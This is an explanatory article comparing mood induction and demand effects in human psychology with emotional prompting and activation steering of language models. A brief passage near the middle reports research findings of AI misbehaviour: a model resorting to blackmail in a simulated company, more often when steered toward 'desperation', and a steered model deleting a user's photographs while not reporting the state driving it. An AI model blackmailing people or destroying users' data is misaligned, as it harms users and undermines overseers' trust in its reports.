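# Mood induction in people and emotional prompting of language models: demand effects, replication and safeguards

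## What are mood induction, demand characteristics and emotional prompting?

In mood induction, a researcher uses a standard procedure to change a participant's mood temporarily. Psychologists have used it since the 1960s to study how sadness, elation or anxiety affects memory, judgement and behaviour. For almost as long, they have disagreed about whether participants feel the mood or only give the answers the experimenter seems to want. Since 2023, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Emotional prompting means adding emotional text to a model's input to change what the model reports or does.

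The best-known human procedure comes from Velten (1968), in *A laboratory task for induction of mood states*. Volunteers read aloud 60 sentences, which in the gloomy version began with "Today is neither better nor worse than any other day" and ended with "I want to go to sleep and never wake up". They then ticked the adjectives that applied to them on a long list. Out, Goudbeek and colleagues (2020) recount in *Gradual positive and negative affect induction* that readers of the gloomy set ticked more adjectives describing a depressed mood than readers of a cheerful set, and spoke fewer words during the tasks that followed.

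In 2025 Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues did something close to this with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They used the state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which has 20 items on how the respondent feels at this moment and gives a total between 20 and 80. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) summarise the results in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*. When GPT-4 was given only the items, it scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. When it first read a story about a car accident or a military ambush, it scored in the range for high anxiety. When a relaxation text followed the story, its score fell, but stayed above its score on the items alone.

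In both experiments, the experimenter presented distressing text and then a questionnaire, and the score changed as expected. It is much harder to establish whether the two scores mean the same thing.

### Moods, emotions and the parts of an experiment

Psychologists use *mood* for a mild, lasting state that isn't about anything in particular, and *emotion* for a brief state that is about something. *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions* gives the example of a man who is proud of having saved a child from drowning. A specific event can still set off a mood, as *Mood effects on semantic processes* points out. In practice, researchers don't always keep the two terms separate. According to *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, sport psychologists often treated them as interchangeable, and adopted convenient questionnaires before agreeing on what the questionnaires measured. Researchers who study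 language models are equally imprecise, and write of induced emotions, emotional states or anxiety for much the same procedure.

The experimental terms are easier to define. *Evidence for mood-dependent attentional processing in asthma*, a study of how mood affects attention to health threats, has a typical design. Volunteers were randomly assigned to a depressed-mood or neutral condition. The depressed-mood group spent eight minutes reading statements about sadness and loneliness while Barber's *Adagio for Strings* played. The neutral group read historical facts and descriptions of objects while listening to Brahms. Everyone filled in a mood questionnaire before and after.

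*Random assignment* means allocating people to groups by chance, which prevents those who were already gloomy from collecting systematically in one group. The neutral group is the *control condition*. Its members did everything the others did except read or hear the sad material, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to the eight minutes of reading alone. The mood questionnaire is a *manipulation check*, a measurement of whether the procedure produced the intended state. The *downstream effect* is the change in memory, judgement or behaviour that the researchers wanted to study and attribute to the mood, in this case a change in attention to health threats.

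All of these parts except random assignment reappear in one of the earliest model studies. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) preceded each question with either a text of about 100 words describing something that causes anxiety, a neutral text stating a fact, or nothing. Their manipulation check was a 21-item anxiety questionnaire, and all six models that answered it consistently scored higher after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. The downstream measure was social bias. One item described a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a cab and asked who was not comfortable using the phone, where the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell.

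Compared with no text, anxious and neutral texts both made biased answers more likely, with regression coefficients of 0.62 and 0.71 that Coda-Forno and colleagues could not tell apart. Without the neutral condition, they would have credited anxiety with an effect that plain factual text also produced. Texts with higher anxiety scores were associated with somewhat more bias (a coefficient of 0.08), so the emotional content may have some effect of its own. Oddly, the researchers used the trait version of their questionnaire for the manipulation check. In people, that version measures a fairly stable tendency towards anxiety, which a hundred words of text should not change very much.

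Such a study doesn't need random assignment, because researchers can use an identical copy of the model in each condition, which psychologists can't do with people. Copies of a model can still answer the same question differently, so Schulz and Scheuber insist on comparing many repeated runs rather than single replies.

### Demand characteristics and the good subject

A control condition does not stop volunteers from thinking about the experiment they are in, a difficulty that Martin Orne, then at Harvard Medical School, described in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). The paper begins with how much volunteers will put up with. When Orne's group asked casual acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they wanted to know why. Other people, whom the group had first asked to take part in a brief experiment, typically responded to the same request by asking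 "Where?"

Orne's colleagues then looked for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse it. They gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to perform per sheet, took away the volunteer's watch and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, a card told volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They kept going for hours, and explained afterwards that it must have been a test of endurance. Orne admitted that these were informal trials with three or four people per group, but they led to an account of volunteers' motives that psychologists still use. In this account, volunteers hope the study will contribute to science, so they want it to work, and they want to have been a *good subject*, someone whose behaviour supports the hypothesis. Volunteers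 often asked at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?", and Orne took the question as a sign of this concern.

A volunteer has to guess the hypothesis to play that part. Orne used the term *demand characteristics* for "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These cues include campus rumours, the wording of the advertisement, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself, which is easily overlooked. Orne remarked that if a test is given both before and after a treatment, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

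That remark applies directly to mood induction. Giving participants a mood questionnaire, eight minutes of sad sentences and the same questionnaire again is a test given twice around a treatment. Velten also asked participants to try to feel the mood that the sentences suggested, as *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* records. Random assignment does not solve this, because the gloomy group receives hints to feel gloomy along with its sentences and the neutral group does not.

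Orne thought that volunteers play the good subject largely without knowing it, which is different from lying. He also thought that hints work best when they convey the purpose without being obvious. A volunteer who fully sees through the study may try so hard to be honest that the results shift the other way. Orne didn't think any experiment could be free of such cues, so the practical course was to measure their effects.

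Orne showed how in an experiment with Karl Scheibe. Earlier researchers had reported striking effects of sensory deprivation, in which people are shut away from sight and sound. Orne and Scheibe put volunteers for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, and deprived them of nothing. One group was given somewhat alarming cues, including release forms and a red panic button. The experimenters told ten others that they were control subjects and left the button out. Of 14 measures, 13 differed between the groups in the direction the cues suggested, although only six did so at a lenient threshold for statistical significance. The cues had changed something in those volunteers. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne’s American Psychologist article*, stress that a response to demand can include a real experience, so classing responses as either genuine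 or faked is too crude.

### How a language model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. The text available at each step is the model's *context*, which includes the user's messages, any documents the user has supplied and the model's reply so far.

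Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, articles, computer code and online conversations. This phase, *pre-training*, sets the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. Continuing the story plausibly requires some representation of what each believes and wants. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same is true of feelings, because a frustrated customer phrases a complaint differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents frustration will predict the complaint better.

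Developers turn such a predictor into a chatbot by formatting the context as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's lines. They often add a *system prompt* before the user's first message, with standing instructions on role, tone and rules that the user normally does not see. An experimenter who controls the system prompt can use it to assign a character or describe a situation before the first question. Developers also adjust the model's weights, in a stage called *post-training*, to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describe the result as a character that the model has learned to write, although they are unsure how complete this description is.

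Claude models express distress at repeated requests for harmful material, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward such remarks. They think the model is probably predicting what a human in the Assistant's position would express.

In the GPT-4 experiment, the ambush story didn't change the model's weights. The story was still in the context when the model answered the questionnaire, and the effect would be gone in a new conversation without it. "Mood" is therefore an awkward word for the effect, because only the text lasts. Sofroniew and colleagues studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no persistent activity that represented the Assistant's emotional state, though they add that the model can keep track of such a state by looking back at earlier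 parts of its context.

Demand characteristics also take an unusual form in language models. A human volunteer gets the treatment from the sentences and picks up many of the hints about expected answers elsewhere, from the room or the experimenter. A model has only its context and its trained weights, so the frightening story is both the treatment and a strong hint about which answers come next. The training text, as Schulz and Scheuber point out, contains clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports, from which a model could extrapolate how people answer after a trauma and after a relaxation exercise. GPT-4's scores could therefore have risen and fallen as they did without any process that resembles anxiety.

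### Reported, acted on, felt

The statement that a story made a model anxious can mean any of three things. It can mean that the model *reports* anxiety when asked, that it is in some state that *changes its behaviour* on other tasks, or that it *feels* anxious, in the sense that being in that state is unpleasant. People who are upset usually say so, act differently and feel bad all at once, so everyday language has little need to separate these claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

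On its own, a questionnaire score supports only the claim about reports. Claims about behaviour need other measures. Velten recorded writing speed and decision time, and Coda-Forno and colleagues counted biased answers. A stronger method is *steering*, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Sofroniew and colleagues identified patterns corresponding to 171 emotion concepts and found that adding them changed the model's preferences and its rate of misconduct in tests. They call such states "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply subjective experience.

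A model's behaviour can also change without a change in what it reports about its state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) took a pattern that other researchers had linked to descriptions of pain and added it to three freely downloadable models. Offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, against 16% to 29% under a matching pattern for sadness. Yet in the main experiment, where the questions about its state came afterwards, it named pain in none of 2,880 trials. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could still tell pain from sadness almost perfectly. These models are small by current standards, and a pattern inserted by hand may differ from anything a prompt produces, but the result still refutes the assumption that a state which drives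 a model's choices will show up in its answers.

Neither kind of measurement establishes that a model feels anything. According to Fortune, Ben-Zion, whose group reported the anxious scores, thinks AI models do not experience human emotions and have learned to mimic human responses. If the Assistant is a character, it is also unclear whose feeling it would be, since a novelist can write a terrified character without being terrified. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the emotion researchers Goldenberg and Gross (2026) set feeling aside and would not count a lack of it as evidence against emotions in a model. They doubt that Claude has even functional emotions because, they argue, fear in an animal narrows attention and speeds up decisions, whereas the patterns in Claude change what the model writes without reorganising how it processes anything.

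Confusing the claims can lead people to infer distress in a model that has none, or to overlook distress that is there. A high anxiety score after an ambush story may be a well-informed continuation of the story rather than a sign of suffering. A calm denial is also unreliable, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings, and in Ferrara's experiments a model stayed silent while in a state that was changing its behavior. Self-report is the easiest evidence to collect about a model's welfare, but it is open to both errors.

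There are reasons to worry about safety even if the claim about feeling remains unresolved. Goldenberg and Gross note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs in a simulated company. The figure rose to 72% when Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the model's pattern for "desperate" and suppressed the one for "calm".

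## How do statements, films and memories change people's moods?

Most mood inductions give volunteers something to read, watch or remember. Volunteers read statements expressing the thoughts of a sad or elated person in the Velten procedure, watch events they can react to in a film clip, or recall events from their own lives in autobiographical recall. Experimenters also differ in how openly they name the mood they want to induce, which markedly affects the results.

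### The Velten procedure

Velten devised the sentences to test an idea from psychotherapy. Out and colleagues explain that the therapy made patients aware of how their own verbal interpretations of events influenced their feelings. If the idea was right, emotional sentences should produce matching feelings in people who read them as their own.

Velten ordered the statements in the elation and depression sets from neutral to extreme, starting both with the same remark about the day. The elation set moves through "Things look good, things look great!" to "God, I feel great!", while the depression set moves through complaints that things go wrong however hard one tries. A volunteer in an ordinary mood can agree with the first statement, which presumably makes it easier to go along with the extreme ones at the end.

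The accompanying instruction to feel the mood can be elaborate. Walsh (1986), in *Cognitive Processes as Mediators of Emotion*, prints a full version from an experiment with Australian students. The students were to read each card silently and then go over the statement again and again "with the determination and willingness to really believe it". They could picture a scene in which they would have had such a thought. If they disagreed with a statement, they were to resist the impulse to reject it and try to feel as someone who believed it would. The instructions also stated that the purpose of the exercise was to see whether people can talk themselves into a mood, which makes them a very clear example of what Orne called a demand characteristic.

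The experimenter normally sets the pace. In *Phenomenological Characteristics of Autobiographical Memories*, researchers projected each of the 60 gloomy statements on a screen for about 10 seconds, to groups of 20 to 34 people. In *The Effect of Hunger and Satiety on Mood-Related Food Craving*, each statement stayed up for 12 seconds, for a total of 12 minutes, and participants listened to whichever of two adagios they found sadder. Schare and Lisman (1984), in *Self-statement induction of mood*, used shorter sets and had 72 people read either 25 or 50 statements. Both lengths changed mood ratings, but 50 changed them more.

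Velten had a comparison group read neutral sentences such as "Utah is the Beehive State". Their scores generally fell between those of the elated and depressed groups. One of Velten's seven outcomes was how fast people wrote numbers backwards from 100, and the elated group was faster than the others. The groups did not differ significantly on a test of how people perceived ambiguous material.

The neutral sentences are a flawed control because, unlike the emotional ones, they are not about the reader, so a difference between the groups could come from thinking about oneself. In *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*, a team at Lund University in Sweden wrote neutral statements that do concern the reader, such as "I buy groceries just like everyone else". These affected mood in much the same way as the factual ones, so self-reference is unlikely to explain changes in reported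 mood. It could still matter for other outcomes, because thinking about one's own life may make the mind wander during a later task.

The proposed mechanism is that thoughts cause feelings. A person who rehearses "I have too many bad things in my life" would briefly think like a sad person and then become sad. Researchers have disagreed about which thoughts matter. Cognitive theories of depression give the main role to self-criticism. But in *Somatic Versus Self-Devaluative Statements in the Velten Mood Induction Procedure*, Riskind and Rholes (1983) recount that Frost, Graf and Becker had claimed the procedure's self-critical sentences did not lower mood. Frost, Graf and Becker attributed the effect to sentences suggesting the bodily side of depression. *Content Dimensions of the Velten Mood Induction Procedure*, a 1987 dissertation, remarks that few researchers had studied how mood induction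 procedures work, although they used the Velten procedure more than any other.

Walsh raised a different problem, which is that people can say a sentence to themselves without believing it, and the procedure does not check whether they do. A statement about failure may mean a great deal to one student and nothing to another. The statements' effects are certainly uneven. When other researchers asked undergraduates to rate how 84 such statements made them feel, only 52 ended up in the expected third of the ranking.

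It is also unclear how much the statements add to the instruction. The Lund team tested this online with 445 people, first instructing them all to get into a happy, sad or neutral mood. The participants then watched a film clip for four minutes and listened to music for another four. During the music, some read the 15 statements with the most suitable ratings in an earlier test, and others closed their eyes. On a sadness scale from 0 to 4, the average in the sad condition rose from 0.76 to 1.51 among the readers and from 0.76 to 1.80 among those who closed their eyes.

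The film and music may have produced most of the change before anyone read a sentence, so the statements could still work on their own. But an older experiment compared statements, music, both together and instructions alone, and found no significant difference between them either. It had only 15 people per condition, too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the statements. The two experiments suggest that much of the Velten procedure's effect may come from asking people to feel a certain way and giving them a few quiet minutes to do it.

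### Film clips

Researchers who use film to change people's moods usually show a short scene from a popular movie, and they prefer scenes that have worked for other researchers. In *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media*, Kuijsters, Redi and colleagues (2016) took two scenes from a widely used collection. To induce sadness, they showed a scene of just under three minutes from *The Champ*, in which a boy cries at his father's death. To induce anxiety, they showed the basement chase from *The Silence of the Lambs*.

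Researchers need to pilot-test a film scene that earlier studies haven't used. For *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness*, Mageras, McGinn and Quigley (2026) wanted clips that represented three sources of happiness: absorption in an activity, meaning and pleasure. They showed candidate clips to 73 people who did not take part in the main experiment. The scene in *Dead Poets Society* where students stand on their desks scored clearly higher for meaning than for anything else. But a scene of musicians singing together on a bus in *Almost Famous*, which the researchers had picked for absorption, scored about as high for pleasure. These ratings described what the clips depicted, so the researchers had to measure separately whether viewers felt happier.

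Neutral clips are difficult to find. Researchers have used nature documentaries, screensavers with moving shapes and scenes without emotional content. Documentaries can bore people, and boredom is not a neutral mood. To avoid boring viewers, the Lund team picked a fast-edited programme about magnets, but its viewers still reported feeling slightly less cheerful afterwards.

Researchers can use a film clip to induce a mood without telling people to enter it. Kuijsters and colleagues showed volunteers a film clip of a father's death, and told them only that the study concerned physiological reactions to films and pictures. The Lund participants also watched a father die, Mufasa in *The Lion King*, but they had just read that they should get into a sad mood, so they knew in advance how the researchers wanted them to feel.

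Films are thought to work because they resemble life. Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019), in *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?*, point out that a clip creates a changing situation similar to a real one, without the ethical problems of staging it. They add that written inductions may bring sad words and ideas to mind (*priming*) without making people sad. But two clips can differ in lighting, camera angles and characters as well as in mood, and some people with cognitive impairments can't concentrate well enough to follow a scene.

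### Autobiographical recall

In *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury*, researchers asked participants to recall an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, such as amusement, and to describe the feeling in great detail. Participants had about three minutes to speak but could go on for longer. The researchers set no minimum because pressure to keep talking might have caused anxiety. Before each emotional memory, participants described something neutral, such as going shopping or fixing a meal.

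Other experimenters ask participants to write about a memory. In *The effect of mood on food versus non-food interference among females*, participants spent four minutes writing about an event that had made them feel bad, including how they felt during and after it. They then had two minutes to think about it. The control group described a routine day from morning to evening.

The memory should be vivid, so experimenters ask people to relive what they saw and felt instead of summarising what happened. They may also offer a cue. Fernández-Pérez, Toledano-González and colleagues (2022), in *Use of autobiographical stimuli as a mood manipulation procedure*, reviewed 126 studies and found that words were the most common cue, ahead of music, smells and pictures. A word tends to remind people first of a general period of life, and they then have to search their memory of that period for a particular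 event. A personal photograph shows much of the event and can bring it to mind directly.

Memories are usually thought to change mood through reactivation, in which the original emotion returns with the memory. Brain imaging provides some evidence for this, since recalling an emotional event activates regions similar to those involved in the original experience. The returning emotion may differ from the original, and sometimes very little returns. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Cady and colleagues in which 124 people chose songs they associated with good memories from five periods of their lives, and wrote about those memories. Their average positive mood score barely changed, from 2.74 out of 5 before the exercise to 2.78 after it.

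Asking people to recall their own memories avoids Walsh's problem with belief, because people seldom doubt that their memories apply to them. But the experimenter gives up control over the material. In a group asked to recall something sad, one person may write about a failed exam and another about a bereavement, and the task may bring back a trauma for some people.

### How large is the change?

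Laboratories measure mood on different scales, so anyone who wants to combine their results has to convert them to a common unit. Psychologists use the *standard deviation*, which describes how widely scores are spread around their average. Suppose that a sad group averages 60 on a sadness questionnaire, a neutral group averages 40, and the standard deviation within each group is 15. The *standardised effect size* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

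(60 − 40) / 15 = 1.33

If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average member of the sad group is sadder than about 91% of the neutral group. A randomly chosen member of the sad group would be sadder than a randomly chosen member of the neutral group about 83% of the time. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations large.

An induction can have a large effect size and still leave people less than moderately sad, because effect size measures the change in mood relative to the spread of scores. In the Lund team's experiment, the sad group with closed eyes changed by 1.15 standard deviations, but its average afterwards was 1.80 on a scale where 1 meant "a little" sad and 2 meant "moderately".

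In *The Manipulation of Affect*, Joseph, Chan and colleagues (2020) combined 874 samples totalling 53,509 participants and found an average effect of 1.32, almost the same as in the example. Mageras and colleagues break this down into 1.59 for negative states and 0.91 for positive ones. Joseph and colleagues attribute the gap to a negativity bias, people's tendency to react more strongly to bad things than to good ones. The gap looks smaller for films. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues analysed 45 studies in which researchers showed positive, negative and neutral clips under similar conditions, and found effects on pleasantness of 1.49 for negative clips and 1.22 for positive ones.

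The review by Joseph and colleagues also shows that inductions rarely change only one feeling. Procedures that raised negative feelings lowered positive ones, and vice versa. This makes later behaviour harder to interpret. If people remember less after a sad film, the cause could be more sadness or less cheerfulness, and researchers cannot tell which from a sadness questionnaire alone.

*Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures* (Westermann, Spies and colleagues, 1996) combined 250 effects from 11 kinds of induction in adults without clinical disorders. Films and stories had the strongest effects on both elated and depressed mood, and the effects were especially large when researchers explicitly told participants to enter the mood. For elation, every other method was considerably weaker. For depressed mood, the Velten procedure, music, imagination and a few other methods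 worked about as well as a film or story without that instruction. Mageras and colleagues report that films with such an instruction also ranked highest in the 2020 analysis.

The finding that instructions increase the effect has two very different explanations. An instruction may make an induction work better, because people who know the aim can concentrate on it, add memories of their own and stop resisting. It may also just tell them which answers to give. Either would raise the average on a questionnaire, so the average can't show which is responsible.

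Westermann and colleagues looked for signs of demand in the same data. Effects were smaller when researchers had controlled for demand characteristics or had not told participants the purpose. They were also smaller on measures of behaviour than on self-reports, though still above zero. The reviewers concluded that demand could account for some but not all of the effects. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on comparisons between studies. Researchers who hide their purpose may also use different clips and questionnaires, and hiding it removes any real help that the instruction gave in changing mood.

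Instructions meant to reduce demand effects can still hint at the expected result. The Lund team told participants that no procedure suits everyone and that they should answer honestly, but added in the same message that this procedure "has worked well on a lot of people".

These averages also include people whose mood does not change at all. Clark, in *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory*, puts their share at 30% to 50% for the Velten procedure.

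### How long does the mood last?

Most experimenters measure mood immediately after the induction and then begin the main task, assuming the mood will last. Kuijsters and colleagues tested how long it lasted. They assigned 30 students and staff to either sadness or anxiety, and each person came in on three separate days for a short clip, a clip of about ten minutes and a slideshow of unpleasant pictures. Participants rated their mood before and after the material and then every two minutes for eight minutes, with kaleidoscope patterns on the screen in between. The researchers added the patterns because pilot participants found the empty waiting periods annoying.

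In the anxiety group, ratings of pleasantness stayed significantly below their starting level for six minutes after the short film clip. They were still low eight minutes after the long clip, a scene of forced Russian roulette from *The Deer Hunter*. After the slideshow, the drop was no longer significant by the fourth minute. Ratings of arousal, or how stirred up people felt, were no longer significantly raised two minutes after the slideshow or either clip, although skin sweating suggested that some arousal from the films lasted longer. Each group had 15 people, so small differences from the starting level may have gone undetected.

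Moods returned towards normal along a logarithmic curve, quickly in the first minutes and slowly afterwards. If a researcher spends five minutes explaining the next task, much of the mood may therefore have faded before the task begins. The state the slides induced faded within four minutes, so it might be better called an emotion than a mood.

Evidence is mixed on how long moods induced by the Velten procedure last. Kuijsters and colleagues cite one study in which the mood was no longer evident after an intervening task, and another in which it had gone after a ten-minute wait. In *Toward a Multiple-Method View of Mood Induction*, Sinclair, Mark and colleagues (1994) used a modified version that included an incubation period. They found mood changes up to 35 minutes later, and the groups still differed after various intervening tasks.

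Sinclair and colleagues also criticised the common shortcut of putting a whole roomful of people into one mood and then analysing them as if each had received the treatment separately. People in the same room share an experimenter and any interruptions, so this analysis makes false positives more likely. In their version, they randomly assigned people in the same session to different moods.

Sadness brought on by a memory can also pass within a session. In an experiment by Benau and Atchley, included in the 2025 review by Fernández-Pérez and colleagues, 31 people listened to a slowed-down piece by Prokofiev while thinking and writing about a sad memory. Their sadness rose by 1.25 standard deviations and returned to about its original level by the end.

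One remedy is to keep the induction going. *The Effect of Hunger and Satiety on Mood-Related Food Craving* repeated the sad music while participants did the next task, but the music might then affect the task directly. Another remedy is to measure mood again at the end to see whether it lasted, though Orne's warning about repeated tests applies to this too.

### Weaker results online

Inductions over the internet have been less reliable, at least for happiness. According to Mageras and colleagues, a 2015 meta-analysis by Ferrer and colleagues found no significant effect of online happiness inductions, but this result was based on only three studies. Video worked better than other online methods. Experimenters can't see whether participants at home are watching the clip, so online researchers add checks. Mageras and colleagues asked people to describe the scene they had just watched and stopped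 them from skipping ahead.

Of the 518 people who qualified for that experiment, 166 finished it and passed the checks. Their happiness rose by 0.43 standard deviations on average, but many reported no increase. Matching the clip to the kind of happiness a person valued most made no difference. The Lund team, also working online, reported an effect of 1.35 for cheerfulness, about three times as large.

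Much of that difference comes from what each team compared. The Lund figure compares the happy groups with the neutral groups, which had become less cheerful. That drop accounts for more than a quarter of the difference between the groups. Mageras and colleagues had no neutral group and compared people's ratings before and after a clip. Calculated the same way, the Lund effect is 0.68. The remaining gap may be because the Lund participants had music as well as a film, or because they spent longer on the induction. They also knew they were supposed to become happy, whereas Mageras and colleagues only asked people to watch a clip and describe it.

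## Did the Velten procedure change moods or only answers?

Velten foresaw the objection that people who read gloomy sentences might report gloom only because the sentences indicated what to report. The original experiment therefore included two *simulator control* groups, whose members answered as if they had undergone an induction that they had not. Velten showed each group five sample statements, either elated or depressed, and asked its members to behave as they thought other people would after reading all sixty. *Mood and memory* (Perrig and Perrig, 1988) reports that people who had read the full elation and depression sets differed from each other on five of the seven measures, while the two simulating groups showed no significant differences.

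If the readers had only been pretending, people told to pretend should have produced the same results. They didn't, which supported Velten, but the comparison was hardly fair. These simulators had seen only a twelfth of the material, and they had to guess how strangers would behave, while the readers answered for themselves. Perrig and Perrig suspect that telling the simulators to act elated or depressed themselves would have had a different effect. Velten's simulators may have failed to match the readers only because they knew too little, and later critics set out to test this.

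### Setting expectations against the statements

Polivy and Doyle (1980) repeated Velten's five groups and added two more. People in the new groups read the usual elated or depressed statements, but the experimenters told them that readers tend to feel the opposite of what the statements express. In an ordinary induction, the statements and the expectation favor the same mood, so either could explain the scores. With this *counter-instruction*, they favor opposite moods. People who read the depressed statements should report being cheerful if they only report what they think the experimenter expects, but gloomy as usual if only the statements affect their answers.

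Neither happened. According to Di Fazio (1989), in *Mood Induction Effects on Short- and Long-Term Affective States*, the groups with the counter-instruction showed no significant mood change in either direction and resembled the neutral group. Some simple arithmetic helps to interpret this. Call the effect of the sentences *s* and the effect of the expectation *e*, and suppose that the two simply add up:

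ordinary reading: s + e

reading with the counter-instruction: s − e

If the second result is close to zero, *s* and *e* are about equal, and each supplies about half of the ordinary effect. This is a rough estimate at best, because the two influences may not simply add up and a non-significant difference may not be zero. Some volunteers may also have doubted the announcement that miserable sentences cheer people up. If so, the announcement had less influence than the natural expectation does, and expectation would account for more than half of the ordinary effect.

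Polivy and Doyle also gave their simulators a better chance of acting the moods convincingly than Velten had. They told them that the study concerned how well people can portray states they are not feeling, and asked them to act elated or depressed throughout. Everyone filled in an adjective checklist with scales for depression, anxiety and hostility. The elated and depressed readers differed on all three scales, but so did the two groups of simulators, and the gap between the simulators tended to be larger. On four behavioural tasks the elated and depressed readers did not differ significantly, which Perrig and Perrig take as a sign that the statements had produced little real feeling. But according to Walsh, Polivy and Doyle drew the more moderate conclusion that demand characteristics had contributed to the reported mood shifts without explaining all of them.

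Buchwald, Strack and Coyne (1981) then gave the simulators roughly the same information as the real readers. They provided a summary of the statements, stressed the instruction to simulate, and emphasised that the questions at the end called for honest answers. Under these conditions simulators and real readers performed alike on the tasks, so Velten's most persuasive result, the failure of the simulators, did not recur.

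### Why successful pretending proves so little

Buchwald, Strack and Coyne showed that ordinary participants could have produced their results by acting, but a comparison with simulators cannot show whether they did. *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* cites the objection that people who can fake a mood on request may never do so when nobody asks them to.

The compliance account also assumes that ordinary volunteers disbelieve the cover story, look for clues to the study's real purpose and work out the hypothesis correctly. It also assumes that they then want to confirm it, whether to help science or to feel that their time was well spent. Defenders of the procedure objected in 1986 that there was little evidence for many of these assumptions.

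That objection is strong where experimenters hide their purpose behind a cover story. It is weaker for the Velten procedure, because the experimenter openly asks people to feel what the sentences suggest, which leaves them little to guess. It is less clear whether people would report a mood they didn't feel. If a volunteer tries to feel sad, fails, and then fills in a questionnaire about sadness, Orne's good subject might tick the sad adjectives to avoid spoiling the study. Someone else might take the request for an honest answer literally and report no change.

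A simulator control is therefore much more informative when the simulators fail to reproduce the result. If well-informed people cannot produce it by acting, ordinary participants probably did not fake it. A result that simulators can reproduce may still be real.

Another difficulty is that simulators sometimes come to feel the mood they are pretending to have. In an experiment by Coleman (1975), many people who simulated the Velten procedure ended up in a changed mood, and Perrig and Perrig believe that the same thing happened to Polivy and Doyle's simulators. To act depressed, people have to think of depressing things and behave accordingly, which is close to following the Velten instructions. If simulators become sad, they are no longer a control group, and researchers can't conclude from equal scores that the people who underwent the actual procedure were faking.

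### Measures that are hard to fake

Clark defended the procedure with evidence that went beyond questionnaires. The Velten depression statements reproduced the effects of natural depressed mood on a wide range of measures, including some that Clark thought people probably couldn't fake. Clark concluded that the procedure produces a good approximation of mild *retarded depression*, the slowed-down form in which people speak and move less.

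In the best example, *Induced mood and the illusion of control*, Alloy, Abramson and Viscusi (1981) put 40 women who were not depressed into a depressed mood and 40 depressed women into an elated one, then had them judge how much influence they had over an outcome they could not control. The women in the induced depressed mood judged accurately, while those in the induced elated mood overestimated their influence. This reverses what the same research group had found two years earlier for people in their usual moods, when depressed people gave the accurate judgements. A volunteer who wanted to please would have had to guess that sadness makes people more realistic, which most people would not expect.

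Di Fazio recounts that people told to simulate depression in that work sometimes exaggerated it on questionnaires, which are easy to fake, and sometimes changed in the wrong direction on measures that are harder to fake, such as writing speed. The women who had actually read the statements behaved very much like depressed people on both kinds of measure. This makes the simulator control informative, because the simulators tried to behave like depressed people and could not.

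Snyder and White (1982) tested the effect of expectation without asking anyone to pretend. In one experiment, some volunteers went through the Velten procedure, while others were still waiting for it and expected it to make them elated or depressed. All of them estimated how much time they had spent on various pleasant and unpleasant activities in the past week. Snyder and White said they needed the estimates to understand why the statements affect some people more than others. Volunteers who had read the elation statements reported more pleasant than unpleasant activities, and those who had read the depression statements reported the opposite. Those still waiting showed no such difference.

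Someone waiting for a mood induction has no reason to act sad yet, so this experiment alone is weak evidence against compliance. Another experiment in the same paper avoided this problem by giving only neutral statements to volunteers who expected mood statements, so they believed they had already been through the induction. Their memories of the week did not shift either.

Perrig and Perrig then showed that memory is a weaker test of mood than it seems. They asked 26 psychology students in Basel to study 75 nouns, a third of them pleasant (*sunshine*), a third unpleasant (*funeral*) and a third neutral (*desk*). The students received no mood induction and only had to behave while learning "as if" they were extremely happy or extremely sad. After 12 minutes of reasoning puzzles, they wrote down every word they could remember. The sad simulators recalled an average of 8.0 unpleasant and 6.5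 pleasant words. The happy simulators recalled 7.2 pleasant and 6.1 unpleasant words, a difference that was not significant.

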